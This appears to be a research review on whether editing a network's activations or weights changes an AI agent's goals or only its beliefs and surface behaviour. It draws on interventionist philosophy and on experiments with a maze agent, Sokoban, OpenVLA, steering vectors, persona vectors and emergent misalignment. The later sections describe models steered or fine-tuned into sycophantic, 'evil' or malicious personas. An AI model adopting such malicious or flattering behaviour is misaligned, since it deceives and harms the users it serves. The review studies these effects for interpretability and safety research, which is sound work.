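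A weight edit is harder to assess because it stays in place. The researcher could tell the edited agent to fetch the cheese and then ask what the instruction was. If the agent answers "the coin", the edit has probably interfered with how it reads or stores instructions. If it answers "the cheese" but fetches the coin, a new standing goal is more likely. This again assumes that the answer and the action use the same record of the instruction.

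An instruction can also override a standing goal without removing it. The flight-booking model might book the cheapest ticket for a customer who asks for it, then return to booking the fastest route for the next customer, who expresses no preference. Researchers should therefore test the model both without instructions and with instructions that conflict with the goal.

### Interventions on mental states

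The philosopher John Campbell applies interventionism to similar questions about human minds. Suppose you believe that a man is stroking his chin, and you also believe that he thinks you need to shave. For Campbell, the first belief causes the second if an intervention that removed the first would also remove the second. The first doesn't have to be a good reason for the second, and we don't have to find a mechanism connecting them.

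M1 is awkward to apply to people because they usually want things for reasons, and an intervention that meets M1 would make a desire independent of those reasons. *Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman 2018) reports Campbell's claim that this "surgical" requirement forces interventionists to amend their account for psychology. The difficulty seems smaller for networks, where edits routinely override whatever normally sets G. Such an edit can show what G does even if the agent had no reason to change its goal.

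Campbell replaces the demand for rationality with a demand for control variables, which should have large, specific and systematic effects, like the controls of a car. Campbell adds in *Is Psychology Ineliminable from Psychiatry, in Finding the Causal Structure of Disorders?* that the rule from cause to effect should be computable and cover every value of the cause, without needless redundancy, and that local processes should be able to change the cause. In the corridor, G meets this standard if setting it to "cheese", "coin" or "lemon" sends the agent to the matching object wherever it is. A complete list of the activation states that end with the agent at the coin would not meet it, even if it predicted the outcome perfectly, because it provides no simple rule and nothing in particular to adjust.

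*Against Explanatory Minimalism in Psychiatry* (2015) objects that control variables do not explain what makes a state mental. The objection also applies to the agent in the corridor. Suppose the agent always walks towards the brightest object, and the edit makes the coin look brighter than the cheese. The agent will follow the coin when the objects move, and it may still answer correctly about the cheese. The variable "which object looks brightest" systematically controls the agent, but most people wouldn't call it a goal.

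A goal should also combine with beliefs about how to reach it. If a glass wall blocks the direct route to the coin and there is a way round to the left, an agent that wants the coin should start by walking away from it, while the agent that follows brightness would walk into the glass. Passing this test would bring the variable closer to the ordinary idea of a goal, though people may disagree about how much more is needed. According to the review *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell*, Campbell argues in a later book that we know about causal mental processes through imaginative understanding of other people, and that such processes are unique to humans. On that view, an agent could pass all these tests and still not have a goal in the sense that people do.

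Psychologists also have trouble changing one mental state at a time. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that their interventions are typically both fat-handed (they change other variables besides the target) and soft (they influence the target without fully determining its value). For example, the ordinary way to stop someone wanting the cheese is to tell them that it is mouldy, which works by changing a belief.

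He identifies two further problems. Psychologists cannot reliably measure what an intervention did, so they don't know how fat-handed it was. They also usually establish effects across a group, and these group effects are not enough to infer what causes what in any one person.

Researchers who edit a network can rerun the same input, so they do not have to infer an individual effect from a group average. But they still have trouble measuring what an edit did to the agent's beliefs.

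Eronen lists the philosopher Michael Rescorla among those who think interventionism captures causal reasoning in psychology. One can defend such reasoning without claiming that experiments change only one mental state. In 2004, Wendy Adams and colleagues changed people's built-in assumption that light comes from above, which affects the shapes they see. The participants also acquired other beliefs, such as that they had taken part in an experiment. If models that treat perception as a kind of statistical inference are correct, these beliefs could affect what people saw only by altering the assumption about light or one of the model's other quantities. The experiment left those other quantities alone, so on these models it can still count as an intervention on the assumption.

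An edit to G could likewise change beliefs that don't affect where the agent walks. But the argument about light depends on a fairly detailed theory of which mental quantities affect perception, and researchers have no comparable theory for a language model's goals.

### Systems that adapt

A different approach starts from a definition of agency. Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2022 that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (the rule that gives an action for each situation) if their actions influenced the world differently. In the corridor, a researcher could reverse the controls, so that the command "left" moves the agent to the right. An agent that wants the coin should learn to give the command "left" when the coin is on the right. An agent with a fixed bias towards the command "right" would keep giving it and end up at the cheese.

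This test changes the mechanism that connects actions with their results. G and B stay the same, except for what the agent learns about the controls. If the agent adapts, that is evidence that its behaviour depends on where its actions lead, but not about which goal it has, because an agent that mistakes the coin for cheese would adapt in the same way.

A trained network with fixed weights can adapt to the new controls only if it can detect and respond to them within a run. If it fails to adapt, it may have no goal, or it may just be unable to learn quickly enough. Retraining it with the new controls would give it another chance, but might also give it a new goal.

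### Goals as patterns in behaviour

So far G has been a separate variable inside the agent, but some philosophers deny that a goal has to be one. On a view associated with Daniel Dennett, to have a goal is to behave in a way that others can predict well by assuming that goal. A system could then have a goal even if no part of it stored that goal.

An agent could navigate 100 rooms by following a list that gives one direction for each room. Suppose every direction leads to the cheese. Anyone who assumes that the agent wants cheese will predict its movements perfectly, even though no item on the list is the goal. Changing one item makes the agent go the wrong way in one room. If all 100 are changed to lead to the coin, the agent behaves like one that wants coins.

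Someone who takes goals to be patterns can say that rewriting the list changed this agent's goal, while someone who takes them to be separate internal variables would say the agent never had one. They agree about every movement the agent makes and can also agree that the rewriting caused the new pattern. Researchers can test that causal claim much as before, by swapping the objects, blocking the direct route and giving the agent new information.

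They can no longer claim that the edit changed the behaviour by first changing the goal. If the goal consists in the pattern, it is not a separate cause of the movements that make up the pattern. M2 requires the edit to work only through G, but there is no separate G for it to work through. "It went right because it wants the coin" may still be useful for predicting what the agent will do in other rooms, but it does not identify an earlier event that made the agent turn.

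The two views also differ when two descriptions fit everything the agent does equally well, including its answers and what it puts in the fridge. Suppose one description is that it wants the coin, and the other is that it wants cheese and mistakes the coin for cheese. If goals are patterns, there may be no fact about which description is right. If they are internal variables, one may still be right, and experiments on the activations might show which.

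For some purposes, a pattern is enough. Eronen suggests that psychologists could look more for robust patterns that are not causal, because mental states are so hard to intervene on. But a pattern may not extend to new situations. For example, the past behavior of the agent with the list doesn't help us predict what it would do in room 101.

Testing an edit in rooms that weren't used to find it can provide evidence for an internal variable. Suppose researchers find an edit using only two rooms, and it sends the agent to the coin in 98 others, including rooms where it has to take a detour. If the agent relied on a list with a separate entry for each room, changing the entries for two rooms would do nothing in the rest. The result therefore favours a variable that the agent uses in every room. The evidence is stronger if other changes to the same variable send the agent to the cheese or to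 a lemon.

Such a variable may exist at one level of description and perhaps not at another, as in an example from Campbell. Some people agree to meet at a certain place every Monday at 4.15. Martian physicists watching them can calculate the motion of every body, but may find no physical variable that systematically controls when and where the people gather. The agreement does control it, since changing the agreed place or time moves the meeting. Testing this doesn't require locating the agreement in a single brain cell, and researchers may not need to locate a goal in a single activation either. But they do need to find a change that redirects the agent as systematically while its beliefs about the room stay the same.

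## What edits to trained agents and language models have shown

Experiments on trained systems rarely include both of the tests used for the agent in the corridor. To judge these experiments, we need to know what the researchers edited, what they held fixed, what changed and in how many contexts, and which rival explanations they ruled out.

### Cheese in a maze

The closest real counterpart of that agent is a network with 3.5 million parameters that navigates mazes. In training, it was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes heads for the corner instead. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran it in about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, and it reached the cheese in 71 per cent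 of them.

About halfway through the network, 128 channels each hold a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, high activations mark the position of the cheese. When the researchers set a single activation at another position to a high value, the agent often walked there and ignored the real cheese. They could not send it everywhere, and squares far from the route to the corner were harder to reach. In 13 × 13 mazes without any cheese, the average probability per step of walking straight to the chosen square was 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

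Mini and colleagues conclude that they steered which goals the network pursued, but the edit may have changed only the network's representation of where the cheese is. The 11 channels change when the cheese moves, as expected of a belief about its position rather than a goal. In 200 mazes, copying these channels' values from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's most likely move at the fork 40 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. This suggests that the channels mostly carry information about the cheese's position, but also carry something else.

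Another edit subtracted a "cheese vector", the network's activations with the cheese present minus its activations without it. In a test on 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. The evidence suggests that the agent stopped seeing the cheese rather than stopped wanting it. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas an agent that no longer wanted cheese would ignore it anywhere. Subtracting the vector also usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. These last two findings come from looking at individual mazes, not from a count.

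Mini and colleagues also made a vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the path reached further into the corner. Adding the vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. They suggest that the vector raises the priority of going there. This would be closer to a change of goal, but the two mazes differed in layout, so the vector may only make the network represent the corner as easier to reach. The experiments show that researchers can partly control where the network represents the cheese as being, and can draw the agent towards the corner, though it is unclear why the corner vector has this effect.

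### Plans for moving boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. They trained simple classifiers on its activations to predict two things about each square of the board: the side from which the agent will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. These predictions usually form connected routes when drawn as arrows on the board. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve a plan.

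The team then designed levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent takes the short route without edits. They added the direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and the direction for an arrow to the start of the long one. They made 25 levels for the agent's own route and 25 for the route of a box, and expanded each set to 200 by rotation and reflection. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

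| Levels solved by the long route (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, learned directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random directions sometimes diverted the agent, so disturbing the short route can be enough on its own. Their success varied widely between draws, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The learned directions still did much better in most comparisons.

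A bias towards one move is a poor explanation of these results, because the researchers marked only the start of the long route and the agent worked out the rest. The agent also still put every box on a target, so whatever goal it had before the edit seems to have survived. But the "never" direction could work by making the agent treat the short route as blocked, which would be a false belief about the level. Researchers could check this by comparing the network's representation of the walls before and after the edit. Until then, we can say that these activations guide the agent's route over many moves, and that editing them changes how it solves a level without changing the end result.

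### A robot's instructions

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, claim to have edited a goal in OpenVLA, a system much more like a chatbot. This 7-billion-parameter model takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces movement commands for a robot arm. They tested it in a simulated scene that allows ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove. The scene is the same for all ten, so only the instruction specifies which task to do.

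For each pair of tasks, the researchers computed the average difference between the activations for the two instructions on the same images. Adding this difference vector to the layer 8 activations at the instruction's words made the robot carry out the other task in 12 of 18 runs (67 per cent), not far below the 78 per cent of tasks that the model completes when told to do them. Because the images were the same, the vector is unlikely to represent a different arrangement of objects. It is also unlikely to represent a bias towards one movement, since the robot had to complete a whole task while the camera image kept changing.

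In later layers, the same kind of edit failed in all 158 runs, whether the team used a fixed vector in layers 12 to 20 or patched the prompt once in layer 16. One of these patches would have looked successful if the team had checked only the first number in the robot's first command. It moved that number 95 per cent of the way towards the other task, but the other five by at most 4 per cent. The model produces these numbers one after another, and it could still use the unedited instruction when producing the later ones. In layer 24, the researchers redirected the robot in 15 of 18 runs by patching the activations for every number in every command.

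Srivastava and Aqlan use "goal" to mean the robot's representation of its instruction. If the robot also has a standing goal of doing what people ask, the edit did not change that goal, only what the robot takes the request to be. The edited variable may represent little more than which task the instruction mentions. When the instruction was not to do a certain task, the robot did it anyway in 95 of 120 runs and got stuck in the other 25. A classifier that read the goal from the activations also gave similar results with and without the word "not".

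The samples are small, so with 12 successes in 18 runs the true rate could be from 44 to 84 per cent, and 0 in 18 is compatible with a rate of up to 18 per cent. In this one scene, an edit can replace the task the robot carries out, as long as the edit comes early enough or covers every command.

### Changing a state or pushing an answer

An edit to a language model may change a state that the model later uses, or may just push the model towards a certain answer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found a way to tell the difference. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a puzzle in which each move changes the state. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The model writes down the state after every move.

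The researchers flipped the bit in the activations at the place where the model had just written it, but left the text unchanged. If the model uses these activations as its record of the state, it should apply the next move to the flipped bit. It did so in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match. An edit that only favoured one answer would not have this effect. Within the puzzle, this is good evidence that they changed something like a belief about the current situation.

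Ordinary steering did not pass such a test. On the same puzzle, a steering vector produced the target state in 64 per cent of new cases, but only 6 to 13 per cent of the vector, measured by its squared length, lay in the part of activation space where the successful edit had worked. The team also steered two models on simple language tasks, turning verbs into the past tense and translating English words into Spanish, with 64 new prompts for each. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the difference between the model's activations when it could work out the task from its prompt and when it could not. At full size, the vectors achieved 54 and 82 per cent of the effect of patching every later layer, but they achieved less than 2 per cent when scaled down to match that difference in activations.

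Shih and colleagues also changed which labels stood for which answers. The unedited models adapted, but steering still partly favoured the old labels, which suggests that some of its effect is to make particular words more likely. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) offers related evidence from three models and four kinds of task. The most effective vectors came from activations recorded just as the model was about to produce the desired behaviour, and the presence of that behaviour in the text did not explain how well they worked.

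A vector made from such activations might contain a goal, since a system with a goal is often about to act on it, but it might contain only the next few words. Shih and colleagues studied one task and one layer in each of the two steered models, so their results don't show how common the problem is. They do show that steering can succeed without reproducing the state the model normally works from.

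### Persona vectors

Some researchers steer with much broader labels. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for personality traits, and studied "evil", sycophancy and hallucination. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait and computes an average difference in activations, much as Ong and colleagues did for their behaviours. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding a persona vector can make a model misbehave in almost any context, and subtracting it can suppress the misbehaviour.

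The description of a trait may include both a goal and qualities that a reply can display even if the model is not pursuing anything. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the description of "evil" includes wanting above all for people to suffer, which is a goal, but also malice, cruelty and deception, which a reply can display without one. Suppose researchers add the "evil" vector to the flight-booking model. If the model insults its customers but still books them good flights, the vector has changed its manner. If it politely books connections that they are bound to miss, a change of goal is more plausible. A score for how evil the replies sound might be higher for the insults than for the polite replies.

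Different vectors can also produce similar changes. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these worked 68 per cent as well as a vector made specially for sycophancy in one model, and 98 per cent as well in another, although the role vectors and the sycophancy vector pointed in rather different directions. A model might stop flattering people because it no longer aims to please them, or because it is playing a character who argues. The paper points out that the difference in direction does not prove a difference in mechanism.

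There is little evidence about side effects. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on 16 factual questions, but the researchers did not test general abilities. These experiments support the claim that a direction controls how strongly a model's replies display a trait, but in the case of "evil", they do not show that the model has acquired a goal of causing harm.

### Emergent misalignment

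Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code can also make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Such narrow training may have these wide effects because it changes one variable that many kinds of behaviour depend on, and a goal is an obvious candidate.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that variable in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after training on bad code or bad advice. They picked 1,000 of the features whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each, then kept the ten with the strongest effect when they limited incoherent replies to 10 per cent. Adding any of these features made the original model misaligned on a set of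 44 questions, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models.

The most powerful feature was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and steering with it makes GPT-4o write like a comically evil character. It also made the model recommend illegal acts more often, but it didn't increase factual errors, which a feature for sarcasm could cause. "Misalignment" therefore covers several behaviours with partly different causes.

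OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that turning back up some of the features that had become less active in training made the misaligned models behave well again. But many of the features that did this best had only a limited ability to misalign the original model when turned down. An edit may therefore remove a behaviour by changing something other than what produced it.

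Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives some idea of what such features might represent. He had the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as cautious. Since the reply was identical, the difference in activations must come from the description of the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects largely shared a few directions.

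Adding these directions to the original model raised the share of misaligned replies from 0 to 45.4 per cent at the highest strength in the planned range. At least 98 per cent of the replies were still coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. Nadaf also removed the directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice. None of the resulting model's replies were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent after ordinary training and 27.5 per cent when he removed random directions instead.

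The second result is striking, but training under different conditions produced different weights, so the result is not the effect of an intervention on the persona alone. The edit also had the serious side effect that the model no longer gave the bad advice it was being trained to give, so it may have kept the model from learning that narrow behaviour as well as from generalising it. Nadaf notes that the two measures are not independent, because both depend on the same scale of alignment. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model, with its weights fixed, is closer to a proper intervention, but this cut misaligned replies by only 36 per cent. Either the misalignment also works through other routes or the edit was too weak.

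Nadaf tried three edits to the weights afterwards, and these did not remove the misalignment either. After one of them, the same dose of the persona directions as before was enough to bring the misalignment back. By contrast, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights before the harmful training began. Removing weights identified from one subject often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. The two results are compatible because the edits came at different times and affected different weights. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that activations from three attention heads are partly interchangeable across separately trained models. These findings make a shared mechanism more likely but do not show that the mechanism is a goal.

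A change in what the model assumes about the speaker would explain much of the evidence. Someone who writes insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, and a model that continues in that person's voice will give bad advice on other subjects too. In the original experiments, presenting the same code as material for a security course largely prevented the wider misalignment. Nadaf's model did not show this contrast in its replies, giving misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

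These studies mainly score single replies, so they cannot show whether a model would keep pursuing harm when its usual method stopped working, as an agent that wants the coin should walk round the glass wall. The evidence supports the claim that a small number of directions can control how often these models answer unrelated questions in the character of a malicious or reckless person. Testing whether a model that plays such a character also has the character's goals would require longer tasks, in which the model must act differently each time to cause harm.
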